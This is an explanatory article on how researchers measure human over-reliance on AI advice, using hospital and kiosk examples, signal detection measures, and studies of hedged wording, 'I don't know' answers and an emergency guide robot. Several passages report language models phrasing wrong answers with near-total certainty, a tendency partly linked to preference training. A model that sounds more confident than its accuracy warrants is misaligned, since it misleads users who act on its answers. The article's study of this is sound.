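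The dominance view also has its own summary measures, and Casolin and colleagues give the formulas. Automation bias compares the odds that someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one with the odds that someone keeps a right answer against wrong advice. In the invented group, that is (7 ÷ 93) ÷ (3 ÷ 97), or about 2.4. A value above one means that the agent tended to lead people away from their own right answers. Detrimental algorithmic aversion compares the odds that someone keeps a wrong answer against right advice with the odds that someone gives up a wrong answer for the right one. In the same group, that is (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (40 ÷ 60), or about 0.17. A value below one means that the agent tended to lead people who started with a wrong answer to the right one.

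All three schemes work best when a question has only two options. Suppose a clinic is on the fifth floor. A visitor first thinks it is on the second, but the agent says "third" and she goes there. The agent changed her mind, but she falls in the same row of the table as a visitor who believed "third" from the start.

### The four main formulas

Two of the formulas ignore the first answer:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers people accepted ÷ wrong answers the agent gave

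under-reliance rate = right answers people rejected ÷ right answers the agent gave

According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, researchers often report the opposites of these rates: the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice they ignore. In the invented group, the over-reliance rate is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%, and the under-reliance rate is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

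The other two formulas come from Schemmer's appropriateness view and need the first answer:

RAIR = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Of the 50 people who began with a wrong answer and received a right one, 40 switched, so RAIR is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. Of the 10 who began with a right answer and received a wrong one, three kept their own, so RSR is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30. A group that always followed the better answer would score 1 on both. The high RAIR alone would not show that seven of the 10 people who began with a right answer gave it up.

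| Measure | Invented group | Experiments reporting it, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | 87% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 78% | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 85% | 13 |
| Under-reliance rate | 12.5% | 8 |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 10 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 9 |

Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis think the field neglects under-reliance. Under-reliance matters for measurement as well as for users, because an agent that everybody ignores has an over-reliance rate of zero, the best possible score.

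Two papers can also use the same name for different calculations. The appendix to the Raees and Papangelis review counts only the people who gave up a right answer and divides that number by the number who first disagreed with the agent. That formula puts over-reliance in the invented group at 7 ÷ 60, or 12%, rather than 85%. Anyone who copies a formula should also check it for errors. In the same appendix, the RSR formula has an identical numerator and denominator, so RSR would always be 1. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) labels both formulas RAIR.

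Real people often err in the opposite direction from the invented ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, with 1,229 people and more than 41,000 decisions. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right (a RAIR of 0.34), and kept their own right answer in 80% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong (an RSR of 0.80). They mostly stuck to what they already thought, which is a reason not to assume that over-reliance is always the larger problem. However, one would expect this of people who already had a view of their own, and many visitors to a public service don't have one.

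### Two kiosks and the cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a city tests two information kiosks, and each gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. At kiosk A, visitors accept 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. At kiosk B, they accept 60 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones.

| | Kiosk A | Kiosk B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
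| Appropriate decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 60 + 16 = 76 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.80 | about 1.52 |

A decision is appropriate here if the visitor accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Visitors to kiosk A made 80 appropriate decisions, compared with 76 at the other kiosk. But visitors who accepted every reply without reading it would also have made 80, so whatever judgement A's visitors used did not improve their score on this measure.

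To measure judgement directly, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to describe how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal. The hit rate is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept, which is the over-reliance rate under another name. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

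d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0, and Z(0.95) is about 1.64. For kiosk A, d′ is Z(0.95) − Z(0.80) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. For kiosk B it is Z(0.75) − Z(0.20) = 0.67 + 0.84, or about 1.52 before rounding. A value of zero means that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. The 100 people in the hospital experiment come close to that, with a d′ of about 0.11, even though the agent nearly doubled their accuracy.

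The companion measure is the response bias c, which describes how willing people are to accept answers of any kind:

c = −½ × (Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate))

c is negative when people lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting. Kiosk A's visitors have a c of about −1.24 and kiosk B's about 0.08, so B's visitors were both better judges and far less inclined to accept.

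The averages that Berger and colleagues report give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicates that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards ignoring advice. These figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, so they are not comparable with the kiosk figures, which cover every answer.

A high d′ does not settle which kiosk the city should buy, because B's visitors also rejected 20 right answers, and the choice depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. If accepting a wrong answer causes a loss of W and rejecting a right one causes a loss of R, the total loss is 16W + 4R at kiosk A and 4W + 20R at kiosk B. B's total is lower when 12W is more than 16R, or W is more than 1.33 times R. For directions to a lavatory, a wrong answer and a needless question to a guard waste about the same few minutes, so A is slightly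 better. For tax-free childcare, a visitor who accepts a wrong answer can lose thousands of pounds, while one who doubts a right answer loses perhaps half an hour on the phone, so B is much better.

The same reasoning applies to a single visitor. She should accept an answer when its chance of being right is more than W ÷ (W + R). If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a needless check, she needs to be 90% sure. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes the general point that the best threshold for saying yes depends on the payoffs, so we can't judge a given level of caution without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

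Researchers can mistake more acceptance for better judgement if they don't measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input, written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also had much the same effect on how often people followed advice whether it was right or wrong. Most likely, the explanations made people follow the AI slightly more often.

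### Following too often, or following the wrong answers

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues at Northwestern University criticize the usual definition of over-reliance for mixing two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, which the researchers call mis-reliance, or she may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions.

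Some measures separate over-reliance from appropriate trust by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information and, for each question, picks either the person's first answer or the AI's. The hospital experiment can again serve as an example, with one point for each correct final answer.

- **The baseline** is the better of two blind policies. Always following the agent scores 80 and always keeping the first answer scores 40, so the baseline is 80.
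- **The benchmark** is the best score the rational decision-maker could reach. Suppose, generously, that the information always shows her which of two conflicting answers is right. She sides with the agent in 50 disagreements and with the first answer in ten. With the 30 people who were right all along, that makes 90. The other ten questions are lost, because both answers were wrong.
- **The constrained benchmark** makes her follow the agent exactly as often as the real people did, in 47 of the 60 disagreements. She follows it on 47 of the 50 occasions when it was right, loses the other three, and scores 87.
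- **The actual score** was 73.

The group therefore fell 17 points short of the benchmark. Three of those points came from following the agent too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 14 came from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, here ten points, so that results from different experiments can be compared on the same scale.

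By their definition, these people under-relied on the agent, following it in 78% of disagreements when the ideal was 83%. They also accepted 17 of its 20 wrong answers. This combination explains a puzzle that Guo and colleagues find in the literature. Teams of people and AI systems often beat the people alone but not the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet most of the mistakes researchers count are cases where people accepted wrong advice.

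Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved results, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination between cases where they should have followed the AI and cases where they should not. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than trying to adjust how much they trust it overall.

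Their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews shows a different use. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people alone did little better than chance. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the people's own answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together beating the AI alone. But it did show that a plain accuracy figure can help people choose when to follow the AI. People who saw that figure had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heat map explaining each verdict, while reliance loss was similar in the two groups.

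The method's weak point is its benchmark, because when every case is a different text, nobody knows how much a perfect reasoner could have learned from it. A generous estimate, like the one above, exaggerates discrimination loss because it assumes knowledge that nobody had. Guo and colleagues used a generous estimate in their main analysis, repeated it with a cautious one and reached the same conclusions. The method also assumes that each person could make a prediction without help.

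### How the share of wrong answers changes the result

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates each have their own denominator, so they do not change merely because the agent makes more or fewer mistakes. Combined scores do. Keep the behaviour at the two kiosks exactly as it was and vary only how often the kiosks are wrong:

| Wrong answers in 100 | Appropriate decisions at A | Appropriate decisions at B | B is better once a wrong answer costs more than |
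|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 0.33 times a rejected right one |
| 20 | 80 | 76 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 87.5 | 75.5 | 3 times |

If visitors behaved the same way in both settings, kiosk B would lead to 20 more correct decisions than kiosk A in a laboratory where half the answers are wrong, but 12 fewer in a service where one answer in ten is wrong. A public service should therefore take the separate rates from a laboratory study and combine them with its own error rate and costs. With one wrong answer in ten, eight visitors in every 100 would leave kiosk A with an error, compared with two at kiosk B. These calculations hold only if people treat a rarely wrong agent the same way as an often wrong one, and they may not.

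Over-reliance is also hard to measure when an agent is accurate, because it gives few wrong answers. Kiosk A's rate of 80% is based on only 20 wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. With 100 wrong answers, the margin would shrink to about eight points either way. An agent that is wrong once in 10 answers has to give roughly 1,000 answers to produce 100 errors, and one that is wrong once in 50 has to give roughly 5,000.

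Sensitivity (d′) suffers more when participants see few wrong answers. If a participant sees nine right answers and one wrong one and judges all ten correctly, her hit rate is 1, her false alarm rate is 0, and her d′ is infinite. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the extreme values. One method, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses to score how well people recognise machines in a chat, adds half a case to the hits and the false alarms and one case to each total. This gives her a d′ of about 2.3. Another method, in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 ÷ n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of trials. If n counts right and wrong answers separately, her d′ is about 1.6. Had she judged 90 right answers and ten wrong ones,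 all correctly, the first method would have given 4.2. So d′ can differ between two studies simply because one included more wrong answers, and it means little for a participant who saw only one.

Reliance can depend on the kind of errors an AI makes as well as the number. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people tell the common cold, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from an AI. One version had learned from balanced data, while the other had seen too many dengue cases and leaned towards that diagnosis. The balanced version helped people get better with practice at matching their reliance to the AI's correctness, but the biased version disrupted this ability. A chatbot whose mistakes mostly take one form, such as presenting old benefit rates as current, may produce quite different reliance rates from one with scattered mistakes. Errors planted in an experiment should therefore follow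 the pattern of the real ones if the results are to apply to the real service.

### What trust questionnaires measure

A trust questionnaire combines people's ratings of several statements about a system into one score. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the Raees and Papangelis review collected ratings of some kind alongside behaviour. Five used a scale for trust in automation, and four asked simpler questions about trust. Trust scores cover the whole encounter, so they don't show whether someone relied too much on a particular answer.

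Self-reported trust is only loosely related to how often people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of .425. The scores accounted for about 18% of the differences between people in how often they followed the advice, and only 7% of the differences in how often they used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the scale separates over-reliance from appropriate trust, because following advice often is sensible when the advice is good. In the warm-chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more trusting people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, to nearly the same degree.

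Behaviour can also change while trust scores stay the same. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with an AI adviser, and some saw a tutorial that corrected their mistakes. People who had underrated their own ability relied on the AI significantly less appropriately afterwards, perhaps because the tutorial made them feel superior to it. Those who had overrated themselves seem to have improved a little. The tutorial had no effect on how much people said they trusted the system, so a hospital that monitored only trust could miss such changes.

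A questionnaire suits the narrower question of whether people's expectations fit the system. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate trust as a match between what users think of a system's performance and its actual performance. The simplest test is to ask visitors how many of the agent's next 100 answers they expect to be right, and compare their estimates with its record. Someone who expects 90 from an agent that gets 90 right trusts it appropriately. She may still accept all ten wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 100%, because knowing how often the agent fails doesn't necessarily tell her which answers are wrong.

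### When visitors have no first answer

RAIR, RSR and the framework of Guo and colleagues all start from the answer a person gives before seeing the advice. A visitor who doesn't know where the eye clinic is can only guess. If her guess happens to be right and she then follows the agent's wrong answer, RSR counts her as having abandoned her own judgement.

If participants can answer "I don't know" and the experimenter counts that as not right, the formulas can break down. RSR counts only people whose first answer was right, so it is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a group with no such people. For that group, RAIR becomes the share of the agent's right answers that people accepted, which is 100% minus the under-reliance rate. The case that matters most to a public service is a visitor who knows nothing, receives a wrong answer and acts on it. That case falls in the top row of the table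 of combinations, which has no label in the appropriateness view.

When someone with no answer of her own accepts a wrong answer from the agent, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance. The main objection to that view is that people might have reached the same wrong answer alone, but this objection is much weaker when the person got her answer from the agent. Researchers can therefore still use the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, along with d′ and c, which they calculate from the same counts. They can also still weight each kind of mistake by its seriousness. Where visitors might already hold a mistaken belief, such as that the clinic is still on its old floor, a comparison group without the agent shows how common that belief is.

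A calibration curve, which Ibrahim and colleagues also propose, doesn't require a first answer either. It plots how often people rely on answers against how often answers of that kind are right. If visitors accept 85% of answers about both opening hours and tax, but the agent is far more accurate on opening hours, the flat curve shows that their reliance doesn't follow accuracy. Records of whether people check answers can also be used without a first answer. Low checking together with high acceptance is a warning sign even when most answers are right.

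An experimenter who wants to keep the first question can offer "I don't know" as an answer and report results separately for people who were right, people who were wrong and people who didn't know. RSR then describes only the people whose first answer was right, and the over-reliance rate among those who didn't know comes closest to what happens at an information desk.

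## Does confident wording make people accept wrong answers?

Visitors who don't know the answer may judge an agent's reply by how confident it sounds. "The eye clinic is on the third floor" sounds more confident than "I think the eye clinic is on the third floor", but with language models, the more confident reply is often not much more likely to be right.

### How sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right

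A speaker is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, she should be right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to answer exam questions and include a phrase showing how sure they were. When OpenAI's GPT-4o used a phrase of near-total certainty in English, it was wrong 11% of the time. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 38% of the time, and its accuracy was about the same whether it sounded sure or doubtful.

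A model also assigns a probability to the answer it picks, which users normally never see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability with readers' confidence in the model's answers. They gave 122 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's ratings were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So the models' probabilities contained information about errors that their explanations did not convey.

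On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the two models got only 50% to 55% right, and anyone used to better performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does less to explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

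One likely reason models sound sure is how companies train them. People compare pairs of answers, and the company tunes the model towards the ones they prefer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that found people prefer answers that sound certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists the training text and the course of the conversation as other influences on how sure a model sounds. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, describes earlier research in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of how good the explanations were.

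People partly correct their overconfidence after a task. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Trent Cash explains that people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. But the models in his study tended, if anything, to become more overconfident after doing badly. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that their remaining mistakes are still written in polished, very confident language.

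### The experiment with "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of wording in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web or use any other source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from "AI system A", an invented search engine whose replies were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

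| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

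First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges moved all three in the same direction, but not significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters. That may be true, but the case for "I'm not sure" over "it's not clear" is fairly weak. When they compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system. Agreement was also 14 points lower on hedged answers than on plain ones in the impersonal group, but only six points lower in the first-person group.

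The group without AI did best and took about half a minute less per question than the group with plain answers. In the group without AI, 93% searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw plain answers. An AI that is wrong half the time is a poor substitute for a search engine, so this ranking would probably not hold for a service that is right nine times in ten.

To see how much over-reliance remained, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong, an analysis they had not planned in advance. Each question had only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, anyone who also answered incorrectly had ended up with the AI's answer. Subtracting participants' accuracy on those questions from 100% therefore gives the rate at which this happened.

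| | Wrong AI answers that people ended up with | Right AI answers that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group with plain answers only | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| No AI, same questions | 35.3% | 22.1% |

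About a third of people reached the wrong answer without the AI, and two-thirds did when it answered without hedging, so the AI misled roughly another third. Hedging reduced this effect, but about half of the people who read "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear" still reached the wrong answer.

People in the first-person group checked hedged answers more often, as a public service would want, searching the web for 34% of them and 23% of the plain ones. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system's answers had included expressions of doubt, 102 of 186 people thought it had been unable to answer properly. A few gave reasons that wouldn't prompt anyone to check, such as avoiding legal liability or trying to seem human.

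The experiment ran in September 2023, with answers from that July, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. People have had much more practice with chatbots since then, and it is unclear whether that has made them more or less alert to hedges. The closest follow-up, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), used similar medical questions but showed doubt through bars, diagrams and colour instead of phrases, so it doesn't show whether the wording effect has lasted.

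### When a hedge helps

Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. Hedges are useful when wrong answers are more likely to be hedged than right ones. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges on six of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. Six of the 15 hedged answers (40%) are wrong, compared with four of the 85 plain ones (about 5%), so a visitor who hears a hedge has good reason to ask a nurse.

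If the agent hedges on six of the ten wrong answers and 54 of the 90 right ones, hedged and plain answers are equally likely to be wrong, so hedging doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

| | Hedges more often when wrong | Hedges equally often on both |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Plain answers that are wrong | 4 of 85 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
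| Over-reliance rate if people reject every hedged answer | 40% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate if people reject every hedged answer | 10% | 60% |

Visitors who heed the hedges avoid the same six errors with either agent, but they also turn down nine right answers when the hedge is informative and 54 when it is uninformative.

Rejecting the first agent's hedged answers makes sense if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For the second agent, the threshold is nine times for both hedged and plain answers, so a sensible visitor would ignore the hedges and check either all of its answers or none.

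Real visitors don't obey every hedge. If people reacted as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the first agent's hedges would have these effects over 1,000 answers, compared with an agent that drew the same reactions as the plain answers in each group:

| | Fewer wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected | More right answers rejected if it hedged equally often on both |
|---|---|---|---|
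| First-person hedge | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Impersonal hedge | 9 | 11 | 63 |

These rough figures come from an unplanned analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that the gain from hedging may be modest. If an agent is right nine times in ten, there are many more right answers that a hedge could make people doubt than wrong answers it could help them catch. People might learn to respond more strongly to hedges that prove informative, but few visitors ask enough questions to learn this.

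The agent in the example hedges more accurately than the models that Steyvers and colleagues studied could have. The best of those models, a small version of GPT-4o, had internal probabilities that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumption as d′, an agent that good would have to hedge on about 18 right answers, not nine, to flag six of the ten wrong ones. Only 25% of its hedged answers would be wrong.

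Steyvers and colleagues tested whether wording that matches a model's confidence helps people judge its answers. They showed another 179 people explanations of several lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, people were better at judging the model's accuracy and spotting its errors.

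Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They could rely only on their own knowledge and the model's reply, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. Visitors can learn from a doubtful phrase that an answer may be wrong, but they also need a more reliable source to check.

### Greetings, earlier answers and other languages

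The same phrase can have different effects depending on the context. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a trivia game in *REL-A.I.* Players saw a question, such as the capital of Estonia, and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the unseen answer, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later for no points. The researchers used phrases that nine language models of the time, including GPT-4, often produced. Each of the three experiments had 50 players, and the points did not affect their pay.

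In one experiment, each player met two agents. One mixed phrases of high and moderate certainty, and the other mixed moderate and low. Players relied on the agent in these shares of cases:

| | Agent that otherwise sounded sure | Agent that otherwise sounded doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty ("I'm certain it's...") | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate ("I believe it's...") | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Low ("It could be...") | not used | 9.6% |

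Players trusted moderate phrases more when they came from the agent that usually sounded less sure. The average gap was only five points, but it reached about 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's...". If a service makes its agent more cautious throughout, visitors may therefore rely more on its moderate phrases. The service may also lose some visitors, since 74% of players were willing to work with the more confident agent again, compared with 40% for the less confident one.

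Greetings had a smaller effect. When an agent opened half of its replies with a line such as "I'm happy to help!", players rated it much warmer but relied on it only about 1.7% more on average. Zhou and colleagues emphasize a 30% difference in reliance between players who saw an agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. But this comparison groups players by their own opinions, so it doesn't show that greetings caused the difference. The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, which stayed friendly throughout, had a larger effect.

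Players also relied on the agent's answers more in mathematics than in law. They relied on "I'm certain" phrases 90% of the time for college mathematics and 83% for law, and on low-certainty phrases 15% and 7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at arithmetic, an assumption that is unreliable for language models. In a public service, people might therefore trust a benefit calculation more than a statement of the rules behind it, but the game did not test questions about benefits.

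Because players never saw an answer, the game measures how people respond to phrases, not how often they accept wrong answers. It also leaves out plain statements with no phrase of certainty, which most chatbots produce by default. Rathi and colleagues, who reused the game with bilingual speakers, report that people rely on plain statements even more than on "I'm certain". Removing words like "definitely" from an agent's replies would probably do little to reduce over-reliance, since people already treat a plain answer as certain.

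The bilingual version had 45 people for each of three language pairs, and each person played half the game in English and half in French, German or Japanese. They relied on strongly worded English answers 66% of the time, compared with 95% in the original game. The rates evidently depend a good deal on the questions and the players, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than the rates themselves. People relied on strongly worded Japanese answers 79% of the time. Those who played in Japanese were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because phrases like "I think" are a normal part of polite Japanese. A city that translates its agent's hedges word for word cannot assume that they will make users equally cautious in every language.

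### Why fewer people say "I don't know"

In mid-2026 the press reported that people with access to AI almost stop admitting that they don't know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* described a fall from 44% to 3%. The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

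Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI for help. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so relying on it could not be a sensible policy. In the experiments that offered no money for accuracy, the share of "I don't know" answers was 17% to 44% without AI and 1% to 6% with it. The largest reported fall was from 44% to 3%. Pooled across these experiments, people with AI gave the right answer 9.2% of the time and people without it 27.5%, so some participants must have given up answers they could have got right alone. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rating was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

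In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI who were paid this way rated their confidence at 73.5, so answering seemed worthwhile, but they were right only 17% of the time. The payments led people to ask the AI less often and made them somewhat more accurate, but "I don't know" remained rare, at 8% or less with AI compared with 21% to 41% without. Showing the advice automatically, as many search engines now do, made little difference.

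Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments can't show whether confident wording caused the result, because they compared AI answers with no AI and never varied how sure the answers sounded. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* nevertheless attributes the result to our tendency to trust recommendations because they are presented confidently. It appears to describe the same study, though it credits the work to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply, but they list trust in the AI and the lower effort of committing to an answer as other possible explanations.

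Fewer "I don't know" answers would also be a good result if the AI were usually right, because people would be gaining correct information they lacked. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

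## Do a face, a voice or a body make people accept more wrong answers?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used text on a screen. If a hospital replaces its text kiosk with an animated receptionist or a robot by the lifts, the language model and its error rate may stay the same, but the answers will come with a face, a voice or a body. Researchers have opposite expectations about how this affects people's judgement.

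### Why human likeness might raise acceptance, or lower it

The expectation that people believe human-like agents more readily goes back to Clifford Nass and colleagues, who argued in 1994 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. S. Shyam Sundar added in 2008 that human-like features trigger rules of thumb about credibility. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes both ideas and cites experiments in which gestures, voices and expressive behaviour raised people's ratings of robots.

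The opposite view is that a human-like agent raises expectations it can't meet. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argued in 2017 that people expect very human-like agents to behave like humans, and trust them less when they don't. Researchers who ran a 2026 experiment with a gesturing robot hold a similar view. Drexel University titled its account of the work *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

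Both could be right, because they concern different moments. The first applies to an answer the visitor has no reason to doubt, while the second takes effect only once she notices that something is wrong. If a friendly animated receptionist sends her to the third floor and she finds the clinic gone, her disappointment protects her only from the next wrong answer. Many visitors to a public service may never ask a second question. Disappointment may also make her doubt the agent's right answers, in which case she has become more sceptical without getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

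### People who followed a robot they had seen fail

The best-known experiment on over-trust in robots involved a fake fire. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes it, and the university's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives more detail on the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the research was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which makes this a Wizard of Oz study. In some cases the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

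The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door they saw the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those 13 to refuse. With a group that small, the result is compatible with a true rate of following the robot as low as about 75%.

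The main trial is hard to use as a measure of over-reliance because the robot pointed to a real exit. People trusted a guide they had reason to doubt, but they did not accept a wrong answer. The researchers had the robot give wrong directions only in smaller follow-up trials, which seem to account for the other 16 volunteers. In one of these, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people did not leave by the safe route they already knew. Some went towards the dark room even though furniture blocked it. The summaries don't give the number who did, and those who failed to leave safely could include people who stood hesitating in the hallway.

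Robinette and colleagues suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure in an emergency with little time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered: the volunteers may have known they were in no danger, young students may be unusually trusting of technology, and people may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. The last two would apply to almost any study in which a researcher hands someone over to a robot. According to Georgia Tech, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

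The experiment also cannot show that the robot's body mattered, because it had no comparison group that followed a lit sign, a recorded announcement or a human guide. It therefore doesn't support the Monitor's headline about humans. People might have followed the robot largely because of a label with the word "Emergency" on it.

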